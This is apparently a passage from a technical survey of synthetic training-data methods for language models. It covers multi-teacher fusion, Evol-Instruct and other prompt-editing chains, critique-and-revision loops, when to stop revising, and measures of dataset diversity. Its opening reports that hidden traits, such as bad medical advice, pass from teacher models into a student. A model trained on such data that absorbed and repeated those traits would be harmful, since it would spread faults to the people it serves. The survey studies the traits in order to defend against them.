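A new student trained on the jointly written answers included the joke 86.2% of the time, and its preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points above the base model's. The method can't remove a fault that enough of the sources share. In a test with four teachers, Narang and colleagues relaxed the rule so that a token needed support from only three. When three of the four had learned bad medical advice, 36 of 80 answers were bad.

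The method needs each teacher's token probabilities, so developers can't apply it to finished answers from ordinary APIs. Choosing the best of several teachers' answers doesn't give comparable protection, because each selected answer still comes from one teacher. Narang and colleagues' teachers in this experiment all came from the student's base model, and hidden traits transfer most strongly between models that share a base, so the result doesn't show how much of a trait would survive in a mixed pool of Gemma, Llama and Qwen teachers.

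## Editing prompts and answers in sequence

A filter can keep or discard an example but can't improve it. A *sequential edit* is a rewriting step that works on the output of an earlier step. If T₁ and T₂ are two edits and x is a prompt, the result is

x″ = T₂(T₁(x))

Fusion also writes new text, but it combines several candidates that teachers wrote in parallel. A sequential edit works from only the current version, and any mistake in it can carry over to the next.

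The order of the edits can change the result. Suppose one edit adapts a Thanksgiving prompt to German culture and another adds detail. If the cultural edit comes first, the added details concern a German festival. If the detail edit comes first, it might add cranberry sauce and pumpkin pie, leaving more American references for the cultural edit to replace.

### Evol-Instruct

*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, which rewrites prompts in rounds to make them harder. The method started with Alpaca's 52,000 prompts. In each round, ChatGPT rewrote every prompt using one of six instructions, chosen at random. Five of these made the prompt harder by adding a constraint, increasing its depth, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more reasoning steps, or adding input such as a table or code. The sixth was to write a new prompt on a rarer subject in the same domain.

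The instructions for making a prompt harder limited each rewrite to 10 to 20 extra words, because a dataset full of extremely complex prompts could harm the student's performance on other requests. ChatGPT then answered the new prompt. The pipeline rejected a rewrite in any of four cases:

- ChatGPT judged it equivalent to the previous version
- the answer contained "sorry" and had fewer than 80 words
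- the answer consisted only of punctuation and very common words
- the rewrite copied phrases from the editing instruction, such as "given prompt".

The "sorry" rule was meant to catch refusals, though it would also reject a good answer to a request for a short apology. When a rewrite failed, the pipeline returned the previous version of the prompt to the pool for another attempt in the next round.

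Four rounds produced 250,000 prompts and took 624,000 requests to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's difficulty ratings rose with each round. When human annotators compared answers to a new set of 218 prompts, a LLaMA 7B student trained on 70,000 of the examples had a win rate 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's. Vicuna was trained on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. On Vicuna's own test set, the student's lead was only 3.8 points. The training sample came from all four rounds, so these results don't show how much each round contributed.

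Evol-Instruct depends on human-written rules, and a rule that suits one domain may not suit another. For example, asking for a faster algorithm makes a programming task harder but makes no sense in casual conversation. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) therefore has a model list ways to make a given prompt more complex, plan the changes and carry them out. The model then reviews the new prompt and corrects anything unreasonable.

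### Three edits for translated prompts

Mora and colleagues adapted prompt editing to machine-translated data in 12 European languages, including German, Spanish, Basque and Welsh. They used three edits.

The *naturalness* edit rephrases a translated prompt to sound like something a native speaker would write. Its instructions tell the model to match the prompt's formality, leave source code unchanged and never answer the prompt.

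The *cultural* edit replaces references that would seem out of place to a speaker of the language. It may change an incidental foreign location, but must keep one that is essential to the question.

The *difficulty* edit makes the task more complex while keeping its subject and intent. The task must remain solvable, and if it requires extra assumptions, the new prompt must include an instruction to list and justify them.

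Mora and colleagues applied the naturalness edit to every translated prompt x₀, then applied either the cultural or the difficulty edit to the result. The final prompts are T_cult(T_nat(x₀)) and T_diff(T_nat(x₀)). In the earlier Thanksgiving example, the request about Christmas and the one about side dishes would both start from the version with "Erntedankfest".

The difficulty edit changed real prompts much more than the other edits did. One user asked about the difference between Thai ginger and regular ginger. In German, the naturalness edit changed "normal ginger" to the ginger "one normally knows", and the cultural edit changed it to the ginger usually sold in local shops. The difficulty edit turned the question into a request for a structured essay of at least 500 words covering botany, farming, cooking and medicine. The essay also had to include a table and cite at least three scientific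 sources and two cookbooks or culinary articles. A teacher without a search tool would have to cite these from memory and could invent some of them. The study did not test for invented references.

Meaning can also drift over several edits. Another user asked whether someone in the UK can combine a permanent job with a part-time one. The Spanish translation and the naturalised version both kept "permanent", but the cultural edit changed it to "full-time". The difficulty edit also used "full-time" and added a Spanish citizen who works remotely for a company in Spain. The new questions may be just as useful for training, but each differs from the one the user asked.

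The editing model had little chance to correct such drift, because the published instruction templates have a slot for the current version of the prompt but none for the English original. The model could make a mistranslation more fluent but couldn't compare it with the source.

### How the edits changed the data

Gemma 3 27B made all the edits and answered all the prompts. The next table describes the resulting data, with figures for prompts before the slash and figures for answers after it. Diversity is the number of distinct word sequences divided by the total number. Difficulty has three levels and quality has five, with higher numbers for harder text and better text respectively. The last row is an equal mix of culturally edited and difficulty-edited data.

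| Prompts | Length (characters) | Quality | Difficulty | Diversity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 406 / 2,451 | 3.21 / 4.78 | 1.78 / 1.77 | 0.88 / 0.77 | 15.34 / 2.46 |
| Naturalised | 397 / 2,490 | 3.26 / 4.81 | 1.76 / 1.75 | 0.90 / 0.77 | 14.06 / 2.48 |
| Cultural | 470 / 2,352 | 3.28 / 4.82 | 1.76 / 1.76 | 0.89 / 0.79 | 12.11 / 2.51 |
| Difficulty | 1,936 / 5,322 | 4.50 / 4.83 | 2.44 / 2.45 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 3.13 / 2.15 |
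| Cultural and difficulty mix | 1,205 / 3,873 | 3.75 / 4.76 | 1.97 / 2.10 | 0.82 / 0.77 | 4.52 / 2.27 |

The difficulty edit made prompts nearly five times as long in one step, whereas Evol-Instruct's word limit allowed at most 80 extra words over four rounds. The edit also more than doubled the length of the answers. The prompts scored lower on diversity, though longer texts tend to score lower because they repeat more phrases.

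Prompt quality rose from 3.21 to 4.50 with the difficulty edit, but answer quality barely changed, with all five scores between 4.76 and 4.83. The mix scored lower than both of the datasets it came from, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths are noise.

The naturalness edit had little measurable effect on the answers' fluency, and their perplexity rose slightly, from 2.46 to 2.48. Mora and colleagues had expected more natural prompts to produce more natural answers, with lower perplexity.

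The difficulty and quality grades have a similar weakness to the perplexity scores, because Gemma 3 27B judged its own edits and answers. The grading instructions also reward prompts that give enough context and a clear objective, which is the kind of text the difficulty edit adds.

### How the edits changed the student

Each student started from the base version of Cohere's Command R7B, which has 7 billion parameters and was officially pretrained on only five of the 12 languages. Each also learned from other instruction data, mostly in English. In the next table, scores on the first three tests are percentages of correct answers, the translation score is xCOMET, and the last two columns show win rates against the student trained on plain translated prompts. MGSM tests school mathematics, mArenaHard contains difficult open-ended requests, and PolyWrite contains creative-writing prompts.

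| Training prompts | Global-MMLU | MGSM | Include44 | Translation | PolyWrite | mArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 52.5 | 56.2 | 47.0 | 0.786 | – | – |
| Naturalised | 53.1 | 56.5 | 46.9 | 0.791 | 63.8 | 57.7 |
| Cultural | 57.9 | 66.0 | 50.8 | 0.805 | 66.1 | 65.7 |
| Difficulty | 54.5 | 65.1 | 51.2 | 0.816 | 64.6 | 61.8 |
| Cultural and difficulty mix | 57.2 | 67.3 | 51.8 | 0.810 | 66.9 | 67.7 |

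On every test, changing the content of the prompts helped more than naturalising them. The cultural edit was best for Global-MMLU, the difficulty edit for translation, and the mix for the other four tests.

After the naturalness edit, half the prompts in the mix had the cultural edit and the other half had the difficulty edit, so none went through all three. The mix therefore kept many short, everyday requests alongside the long, demanding ones. A full chain, T_diff(T_cult(T_nat(x₀))), would have made almost every prompt long. Mora and colleagues did not test this chain, so its effect is unknown.

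The edits were less reliable in Basque, where the prompt translations scored lowest. The difficulty edit lowered the student's Basque translation score from 0.614 to 0.588. Filtering had cut this dataset almost in half, so the lost examples, the edits or both may have caused the drop. On Basque mathematics, however, the mix raised accuracy from 29.5% to 40.0%.

### Whether the edits caused the gains

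Compared with the translated data, the difficulty-edited data contained about twice as much answer text and the mix about 45% more, estimated by multiplying the number of examples by the average answer length. SFT trains the student on every answer token, so some of the gain could come from the extra text rather than the edited prompts. A fair control would use plain translated prompts with answers as long as those in the edited data.

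The dataset from the cultural edit had about 11% less answer text than the translated one, but the student trained on it scored 5.4 points higher on Global-MMLU and 9.8 points higher on MGSM. The amount of text can't explain these gains, which are the study's best evidence that changing the content of prompts can help.

The results in English suggest that local content is not the whole explanation. None of the edited prompts were in English, yet the mix raised accuracy on English mathematics from 74.5% to 87.6%, a larger gain than the average over all languages. Naturalising the prompts in the other 12 languages gave a win rate of 63.2% in English creative writing, almost the same as the overall average of 63.8%. The skills might have transferred from other languages, or the students might have differed for reasons unrelated to the edits. Training several students on each dataset with different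 random seeds would help separate these explanations.

Another weakness of the mathematics comparison is that the students appear to have taken tests of different lengths. For the translated, naturalised and difficulty students, the scores in individual languages are all multiples of 0.5%, which implies 200 questions per language. For the cultural student and the mix, they are all multiples of 0.4%, which implies 250. The students should have taken the same test, although a difference of 50 questions is unlikely to produce a gap of 11 points across eight languages.

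It is also unclear what share of the training data was edited. Mora and colleagues write that each training set had about 590,000 examples and that around 48% came from their edited prompts, which would be about 283,000. But 12 languages with 10,000 prompts each could supply at most 120,000. Their counts by language total 119,904 for the translated data and 110,050 for the mix, each about a fifth of 590,000. They don't explain the difference, though repeating examples or measuring the share in tokens could account for some of it.

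Human raters preferred the mix in the small German and Spanish comparison described earlier, but translation into those languages was already good. No human raters evaluated the languages in which editing might help or harm most.

The experiment doesn't establish the best order for the edits either. Mora and colleagues began with naturalness because it seemed mild and helpful in early trials, but they report no results for any other order or for the cultural or difficulty edit on its own. The small gain from naturalness suggests that skipping it might make little difference and would save one model call per prompt.

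### Editing only the weak prompts

Mora and colleagues edited every prompt, but developers can also edit only those that seem to need it. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) did this with English prompts for preference learning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

For each prompt, the student model writes two answers and a reward model scores them. If the lower score is below a threshold τ, an editor revises the prompt and the student answers again. The loop ends when

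min(R₁, R₂) ≥ τ

or after three rounds. The lowest reward also decided which prompts to remove in the filtering method that Yu and colleagues adapted. Here, a low reward leads to a repair instead.

GPT-4o was the editor. Before each revision, it rated the prompt from 1 to 5 on criteria such as clarity, completeness and whether it could be answered, and explained each rating. Lee and colleagues set τ so that only about the top 30% of the initial answers reached it. Both answers had to reach it, so at least about 70% of the prompts must have needed an edit.

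The table gives results for Llama 3 8B students, all trained with the same method, DPO. The first column is the win rate on MT-Bench, and the others are win rates on AlpacaEval before and after adjusting for answer length.

| Training data | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.7 | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 33.8 | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| Prompts filtered by reward | 34.1 | 4.7 | 9.0 |
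| Revised answers | 38.1 | 7.3 | 11.8 |
| Revised prompts | 47.8 | 8.9 | 18.8 |

Revising weak prompts clearly worked better than paraphrasing or removing them. The paraphrasing result suggests that rewriting alone doesn't help, and that the editor needs to know what is wrong with the prompt. The advantage was smaller with a Mistral 7B student, whose length-adjusted win rate rose from 13.0% to 14.6%.

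Human evaluators found that 88.4% of the revised prompts kept the original task's intent. Feedback and revision cost about $0.0026 per prompt, or $260 for 100,000 prompts if each needs one round.

### Critique and revision of answers

Developers can also edit the answer and leave the prompt alone. *Self-Refine* (2023) set out the basic loop, in which one model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it. If yₜ is the current answer and fₜ is the feedback on it, the model M produces

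fₜ = M(x, yₜ), then yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

The prompt includes all the earlier versions and feedback, which can help the model avoid repeating a mistake. The loop stops after a set number of rounds or when the feedback indicates that the answer is good enough. Self-Refine improved answers at the time of use. Reflection-tuning, another 2023 method, applied critique and rewriting to existing training examples.

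Feedback on one example can also be used to revise answers to other prompts. *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025) describes a pipeline in which a model first explains what makes a good reference example good. The model then uses this feedback to write 20 new prompts, half on a similar subject and half requiring similar skills. It answers each prompt and revises the answer using the same feedback. One critique can therefore improve 20 answers, though parts of it may not apply to every answer.

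*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) added a check after each revision. Llama 3.3 70B criticises an answer, revises it and then compares the two versions. If it picks the new version, it starts another round from there. Otherwise the loop ends and the previous version is kept. The loop ran for 3.4 rounds on average, with a limit of ten. In one example without the comparison step, the answer kept getting longer without becoming more useful.

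The results of this method look much stronger when an LLM judge measures them than when answers are marked right or wrong. GPT-4 preferred the revised answers to the best of ten separate attempts 98.4% of the time. It preferred them to single answers 84.8% to 89.0% of the time on three datasets. When the task was to invent an acronym for a title, which could be marked right or wrong, revision scored 81.2% and single answers scored 74.8%, a useful gain of 6.4 points. Cayir and colleagues told the judge to penalise long answers, but a judge may not follow this instruction consistently.

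When trained on the revised answers, Llama 3.1 8B won 70% of comparisons with the same model trained on the original answers, and Llama 3.3 70B won 75%, again with GPT-4 as the judge. Some of the gain may come from the change of teacher, because the original answers came from a public dataset and Llama 3.3 70B wrote the revisions. Training another student on answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote in one pass would show how much the revision itself adds.

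In Lee and colleagues' comparison, training on answers revised with Self-Refine raised the student's AlpacaEval win rate from 5.9% to 7.3%, but adjusting for length removed the gain (11.9% before and 11.8% after). This is a reason to check answer length, because if revision mainly adds text, a student may learn to write longer but not better answers.

A chain of revisions can also supply data for preference learning. *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Synergistic Training-Inference Optimization* (2025) uses the first answer as the worse example in each pair and the last as the better one. Since the last answer is not always better, the pipeline then filters the pairs with fixed rules or a reward model.

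### When revision adds errors

A model that revises every answer will sometimes damage a correct one. Let a be the share of answers that are correct. In one round, suppose that the model repairs a wrong answer with probability r and spoils a correct answer with probability d. The new share is

a′ = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

Let a be the share of answers that are correct before a round of revision, r the chance that revision fixes a wrong answer, and d the chance that it makes a correct answer wrong. Revision raises the share of correct answers only if a is below r/(r + d). With r = 0.3 and d = 0.1, this limit is 0.75. If 60% of the answers are correct at first, the share rises to 66% after one round, 69.6% after two and 71.8% after three. If 90% are correct at first, one round lowers the share to 84%.

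The calculation assumes that r and d stay constant, which is unlikely because the errors left after several rounds are probably the hardest to repair. It still shows why gains shrink with each round and why the same editor can improve poor data but harm good data.

*Learning from Mistakes via Cooperative Study Assistant for Large Language Models* (2023) describes this kind of failure in Self-Refine. Performance fell after two rounds because the model couldn't tell whether an answer was correct and kept revising correct ones. In one example, the instruction for feedback was "Why is this answer wrong?", which assumes there is a mistake. An instruction that allows the model to approve the answer would probably lower d but also cause the model to miss more real errors.

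Another way to lower d is to compare versions after each revision and return to the previous one if the revision is worse. This depends on how well the judge can recognise a good answer. For example, unit tests can reliably catch a revision that breaks a program, but an LLM judge may approve a revision that adds a false but convincing detail.

### Post-editing translations

*Post-editing* is the correction of a draft translation. It includes the naturalness edit and the polishing that helped translation students write more naturally in Li and colleagues' study. When Mora and colleagues compared naturalised prompts with the English originals, the average translation quality score barely changed (79.5 before the edit and 79.4 after). It rose by 2.9 points in Basque, where the drafts were poor, but fell by 3.0 in Czech, where they were good. There were only 100 prompts per language, and a lower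 score may only mean that the prompt had moved away from the English wording.

*Mufu* (Lim, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studied post-editing in 201 languages and scripts. Google's PaLM 2 S drafted translations of English sentences, and smaller models learned to correct these drafts to match human translations. The training set had only 787 sentences. In some versions, the editing model also received translations into up to 20 other languages, most of them related to the target language, which could help it resolve ambiguities.

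The table gives chrF scores, which measure overlap with the human translations. The original drafts averaged 43.3, the score an editor would get by copying them unchanged. The last column gives the share of languages in which editing the draft without other translations improved it.

| Model | Translates without a draft | Edits the draft | Edits the draft with 20 other translations | Languages improved (%) |
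|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XXS | 35.8 | 41.7 | 41.1 | 28.9 |
| PaLM 2 XS | 31.7 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 36.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 34.4 | 44.1 | 45.5 | 32.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 39.9 | 46.3 | 47.6 | 41.8 |

Every model did much better editing a draft translation than translating on its own, but much of this gain came from the draft. On average, PaLM 2 XXS made the drafts worse, and Gemma 7B improved them by 3 points. Gemma 7B improved the drafts in fewer than half of the languages, but its average rose because the gains were large where the drafts were poor. Good drafts were harder to improve.

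The editors were trained on Wikipedia sentences and were also much weaker on news. On news in 112 languages, Gemma 7B's edits lowered the drafts' score from 48.6 to 43.2, and editing helped in fewer than 10% of the languages.

A stronger editor could avoid most of this damage. When PaLM 2 S learned through LoRA to correct its own drafts with the help of 20 other translations, it improved results in 99.0% of the languages on the first test and 91.1% on the news test. Training all the model's parameters instead improved results in only 51.2% and 17.9%. With so little training data, a full update may have harmed abilities the model already had.

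Developers who post-edit prompts should therefore compare results for each language before and after editing, because an average across languages can hide losses in most of them. They could also score both versions with quality estimation and keep the draft when the edit scores lower, although the score may penalise deliberate changes such as cultural adaptation.

### How many rounds to run

Most of the benefit of repeated editing seems to come early. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026), three commercial models revised programs for 50 tasks over ten rounds. The score combined correctness, speed and memory use. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while each round added about the same cost. The loop always kept the best program so far, so the score could not fall, and the study can't show whether later revisions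 would have made the programs worse.

*Write, Execute, Refine* (2026) reports results after each of three revisions to "skills", which are written instructions that help an AI agent use software tools. It therefore provides only indirect evidence about revising training answers.

| Revisions | Average tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67.28 |
| 1 | 70.67 |
| 2 | 76.63 |
| 3 | 75.33 |

The second revision helped more than the first, and the third appears to have lowered the score. However, the percentages fit four groups of 37 or 38 tasks each, and if the groups were that size, the third revision changed each group's result by only one task. The table is therefore weak evidence that a third revision does harm, but it supports stopping after two because the third brought no clear gain.

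Hammar and colleagues treat stopping as a comparison of benefit and cost. Let x be the current score, between 0 and 1, let β be the value of raising it from 0 to 1, and let c be the cost of another round. In their model, the expected gain shrinks as the score rises, and the score never falls. A round that isn't worth its cost now won't be worth it later, so it is enough to look one round ahead and continue while

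β · E[xₜ₊₁ − xₜ | xₜ] > c

For example, a round with Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about $0.01. If a developer values a full-point improvement at $0.20, another round is worthwhile only when the expected gain is more than 0.05 points. A weak answer would usually get more rounds than a good one. In Hammar and colleagues' tests, stopping rules based on this comparison were more cost-efficient than rules from earlier work.

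The rule needs a score and an estimate of the next gain. Both are easier to obtain for programs than for letters or advice, so pipelines for instruction data use simpler rules. *ToolLoop* (2026) generates examples of models using software tools and repairs only those that fail a check. At the stage where it writes the user's request, 18.1% of examples needed at least one retry and 8.05% needed two or three, so the first retry fixed a little over half of the failures. Repairing an example instead of discarding it can also avoid repeating earlier stages.

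Some examples are too poor to be worth repairing. In *ANDES* (2026), a model criticises each answer and estimates from 1 to 5 how much effort a repair would take. The pipeline discards answers that need more than a set level of effort and rewrites the rest. Developers could also leave the best answers unchanged, since an edit would improve them little and could introduce an error.

*Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) offers limited support for leaving good answers alone. Subject experts compared original answers with versions revised after a critique. When they chose a revised answer as the best, they felt it needed no further work in 52% of cases, compared with 42% when they chose an original, but the difference was not statistically significant. They tended to ask for more changes to answers they rated lower, but this does not show whether a model's revision would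 have made the changes they wanted.

Developers can also refine the editing instructions instead of every example. *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (2026) describes a pipeline that tests its instructions on a small sample and revises them in response to feedback, stopping when the sample passes a check or after three attempts. It then uses the instructions for the whole dataset. This takes much less work than revising each example, but a flaw in the final instructions can affect the entire dataset.

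If the third attempt fails, the pipeline uses the last instructions anyway. Lee and colleagues' loop likewise keeps a prompt that is still below the threshold after three rounds. Capping the number of rounds limits computation but doesn't guarantee quality, so a pipeline with a cap also needs a rule for examples that never pass, such as discarding them or reverting to the highest-scoring version.

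## How quality and diversity trade off

Selecting, filtering and editing are meant to raise quality one example at a time. A dataset also needs variety, because a student model trained on thousands of excellent answers to nearly the same request has little chance to learn anything else. Raising quality this way can reduce variety, since a judge or editor with fixed preferences favours the same kind of text each time.

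### Four measures of diversity

The simplest measure counts *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words:

n-gram ratio = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

Here are the ratios for two tiny corpora, with n = 2.

| Corpus | Word pairs | Different pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "write a poem about rain", "write a poem about snow" | 8 | 5 | 0.625 |
| "write a poem about rain", "explain how vaccines prevent disease" | 8 | 8 | 1.000 |

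In the first corpus, "write a", "a poem" and "poem about" each occur twice, which lowers the ratio.

*Average embedding distance* compares meanings. An embedding model turns each of the N texts into a vector eᵢ, and the measure averages the distance over all pairs:

D = [2 / N(N − 1)] · Σ_{i<j} [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)]

Miranda and colleagues use this measure in their PG-Score. Some papers report the average similarity instead, so that lower values mean more diversity.

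BLEU scores a translation by the n-grams it shares with reference translations. *Self-BLEU* scores each text in a dataset this way, using all the other texts as references, and averages the results. A high average means the texts repeat each other's phrases.

*Lexical diversity* usually means how varied the vocabulary is within a text, as in the arbitration study. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, use the term for 100 × (1 − self-BLEU), so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

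### Where the measures fail

Longer texts have lower n-gram ratios even when the writer is equally inventive throughout. By Heaps' law, a text of n tokens contains about V(n) = K·n^β different ones, with β below 1. The ratio V(n)/n is then K·n^(β−1), which falls as n grows. Schaffelder and Gatt fitted this curve to answers from people and from 12 models. Two of their curves imply these ratios:

| Tokens | People (K = 12.51, β = 0.618) | Llama 3.1 405B (K = 28.26, β = 0.531) |
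|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The model looks slightly more diverse in the small sample and less diverse in the large one. The models' answers were also about three times as long as people's, averaging 243 tokens against 79. A fair comparison needs the same number of tokens from each source. Without one, it is hard to tell how much length contributed to the drop in diversity after Mora and colleagues' difficulty edit.

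Prompts can use varied vocabulary and still share a template. "Give three tips for baking bread", "List three ways to repair bicycles" and "Name three reasons to visit Lisbon" have no word pair in common, so their ratio of distinct to total word pairs is 1, but all three ask for a short list. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with embeddings. When GPT-4o wrote school mathematics problems in the voices of different personas, the average embedding similarity fell from 0.427 to 0.308. Most of the new variety was in the "flavor text" around the mathematics, and a student model trained on these problems scored 24%, compared with 22% without personas.

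Average distance can also hide clusters. Suppose half of a dataset repeats one request, half repeats another, and the distance between the two requests is 1. Two random examples differ half the time, so the average distance is about 0.5. A dataset of 10,000 different requests, each at distance 0.5 from all the others, has about the same average.

Translation creates a larger problem for diversity measures. Odumakinde and colleagues' 70,000 examples contained only 10,000 distinct requests, each in seven languages. A measure calculated separately for each language, as in Miranda and colleagues' study, can't distinguish this dataset from one with 70,000 different requests. Calculating the n-gram ratio across all the languages together doesn't help, because a German prompt and its Turkish translation share almost no words and so look like different requests. Developers can avoid the problem by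 recording the original prompt behind each translation and counting the distinct originals, which here gives one for every seven examples. The translations are still useful because the student needs practice in each language, but they add no topics.

Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024), in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, tested several measures of diversity on two datasets of passages written by GPT-4o, one covering 100,000 topics and the other 300,000. The n-gram ratio and most other standard measures barely differed between the datasets. One measure based on clusters of embeddings gave the dataset with more topics a lower score.

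Their alternative has a language model sort ten randomly drawn texts into groups. A draw with C groups of S texts each scores C/S, and the final measure is the average score over 5,000 draws. For example, ten texts in five pairs score 5/2 = 2.5, while ten texts on one theme score 1/10 = 0.1. The measure generally ranked the larger set of topics higher, but it depends on which texts the model groups together.

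### Prompts, answers and teachers

A dataset can vary in its requests, in the answers to any one request, and in the teacher models that generated those answers. Most pipeline steps affect only some of these.

| Step | Prompts | Answers to one prompt | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding source prompts | More topics | No direct effect | No effect |
| Translating prompts | Same requests in another language | No direct effect | No effect |
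| Editing prompts | New wording or content, perhaps in one style | Changes with the prompt | No effect |
| Sampling more answers | No effect | More variety | No effect |
| Best-of-N or routing | No effect | One answer kept | One or several across the dataset |
| Fusion | No effect | One answer written | Several sources, one writer |
| Filtering | May shift the topics | May remove unusual answers | May remove one teacher more often |

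Entropy, which measures how unpredictable a choice is, makes the role of teachers precise. If T is the teacher, then

H(y | x) = H(y | x, T) + I(y; T | x)

The left side is the variety of answers to a given prompt. The first term on the right is the average variety within each teacher's answers, and the second is the variety that comes from differences between teachers. When teachers are assigned to prompts at random, the second term is positive as long as they write differently, but it is zero when a router always sends a given prompt to the same teacher. A routed dataset can therefore draw on nine teachers while the student sees only one teacher's way of answering each prompt.

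### Varied drafts and careful refinement

Raising the sampling temperature can make synthetic questions more varied but lower their quality. Zhu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write programming questions at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0. At the higher temperature, the average similarity fell from 0.450 to 0.365, but the questions were less realistic and the student's accuracy fell from 22.9% to 20.1%.

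Zhu and colleagues measured realism with an *indistinguishability rate*. GPT-4o is given three real examples and one synthetic one, and the rate is how often it fails to pick the synthetic one. Random guessing would give 75%. Some datasets score higher, because an unusual real example can look more artificial than a typical synthetic one. The rate therefore partly reflects how typical the text is, so some of the trade-off with diversity comes from the measure itself.

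BARE aims to get variety from a base model and quality from an instruction-tuned one. The base model is given three examples and drafts a new one. The instruction-tuned model then corrects each draft separately without changing its theme. In one draft, 45 pupils needed buses with 23 seats, and the base model answered that the school should rent one bus and put the other 22 pupils in its van. The instruction-tuned model specified that the school had no van and changed the answer to two buses.

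To test the method, Zhu and colleagues generated 1,000 school mathematics problems in each of several ways. They trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on each set and tested it on 500 real problems. Before this training, the model scored 21.8%.

| Drafts | Refiner | Average similarity | Indistinguishability (%) | Student accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B Instruct | None | 0.421 | 51 | 17.8 |
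| Llama 70B Instruct | Llama 70B Instruct | 0.422 | 63 | 25.4 |
| Llama 70B Instruct | GPT-4o | 0.421 | 70 | 30.8 |
| Llama 70B base | None | 0.313 | 44 | 22.4 |
| Llama 70B base | Llama 70B Instruct | 0.305 | 54 | 29.8 |
| Llama 70B base | GPT-4o | 0.302 | 64 | 35.8 |

Refinement improved the examples but hardly changed how similar they were to each other, so variety has to come from the drafts. With the same refiner, starting from the base model's drafts raised the student's score by 4.4 or 5.0 points, even though the refined problems looked less realistic. Refinement had a larger effect. When the drafts came from the base model, refining them raised the student's score by 7.4 points with Llama and 13.4 with GPT-4o.

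The effect of the varied drafts is less certain than the effect of refinement. With 500 test problems, each score has a margin of error of about 4 points. The paper also reports two scores for the student in the first row, 17.8% in the main comparison and 22.4% in a later one, a gap as large as the benefit of using base drafts.

Results on other tasks were mixed. On programming questions, the base model copied phrases from the samples, and its output was less varied than the instruction-tuned model's. BARE still produced a better student with the smaller Llama models (28.1% against 20.6%), but not with the larger ones (25.6% against 26.0%). On mathematics, BARE's advantage disappeared once the developers had about 100 sample problems to choose from instead of three. Base models are therefore most useful as a source of variety when real examples are scarce. All these tasks were in English,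 and if a base model writes a language poorly, its drafts might be too poor for any refiner to fix.

### More answers or more questions

Early evidence that diversity helps came mostly from pretraining. Chen and colleagues trained models of 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 34 billion tokens of real text plus synthetic passages. Models did better when the synthetic passages covered more topics and were written in several styles for different audiences. Writing more passages per topic helped at first, but the benefit levelled off or reversed.

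This study provides limited evidence about instruction data for two reasons. The researchers fine-tuned every model on the same existing instructions, so the scores after fine-tuning reflect the variety of the pretraining text. They also repeated the smaller datasets to equalise the amount of training, which could have caused some of the harm attributed to low diversity. They repeated the smallest dataset, with 0.58 billion tokens, until it reached 4.5 billion, so the model saw each passage nearly eight times.

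Guo, Tong and colleagues (*When Does Generating More Help?*, 2026) studied fine-tuning directly. They distinguish between generating more data from a fixed source, with the same questions and teacher, and expanding the source with new questions or a better teacher. The source had about 1,800 university-level questions in mathematics or 2,000 in physics. The teacher answered each question until it had 32 correct answers, and student models trained on the first r correct answers to each question.

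A Llama 3.1 8B student trained on answers from DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 29.3% in mathematics with one answer per question and 38.6% with 32. Going from one answer to two raised accuracy by 2.5 points. Going from 16 to 32 raised it by 1.9 points, but took 16 extra answers per question instead of one.

Guo and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by coverage. Suppose that each answer shows a particular skill with probability q. After r answers, the chance that the student has never seen the skill is

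(1 − q)^r

For a common skill with q = 0.5, this is 6% after four answers. For a rare one with q = 0.01, it is still 72% after 32. A skill with q = 0 never appears, however many answers the teacher writes. If rare skills follow a power law, accuracy approaches a ceiling P∞ set by the source:

P(r) ≈ P∞ − A·r^(−α)

where A and α are positive constants. Fitted to results for up to 16 answers, this curve predicted accuracy at 32 with an average error of 0.45 points. A straight line on a logarithmic scale, which has no ceiling, had an error of 0.54. The diminishing returns are clear, but the data only weakly support a ceiling.

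The researchers then kept the total number of examples fixed and compared the full set of questions with random halves and quarters, which had more answers per question. In physics, the full set was best at every dataset size. In mathematics, the full set and the quarter did about equally well in small datasets, and the full set did better in large ones. New questions also worked better than extra answers in a third test, which used questions from mixed scientific fields.

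New questions helped more than extra answers to the original questions only if they came from outside. Guo and colleagues had the teacher write about four new questions for each original, in the style of Evol-Instruct. Adding these improved the student, but adding the same number of examples as extra answers to the original questions improved it more. Mistakes in the teacher's reference answers to its own questions may be part of the reason. The questions had checkable answers, and the balance may differ for letters or advice, where one request has many good answers.

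Making the answers more varied didn't help either. In physics, personas raised the average difference in wording between two answers from 0.48 to 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered the student's accuracy by 0.8 points. In mathematics, eight changes to the procedure, including different temperatures and choosing the most dissimilar answers, had average effects ranging from −1.0 to +0.4 points.

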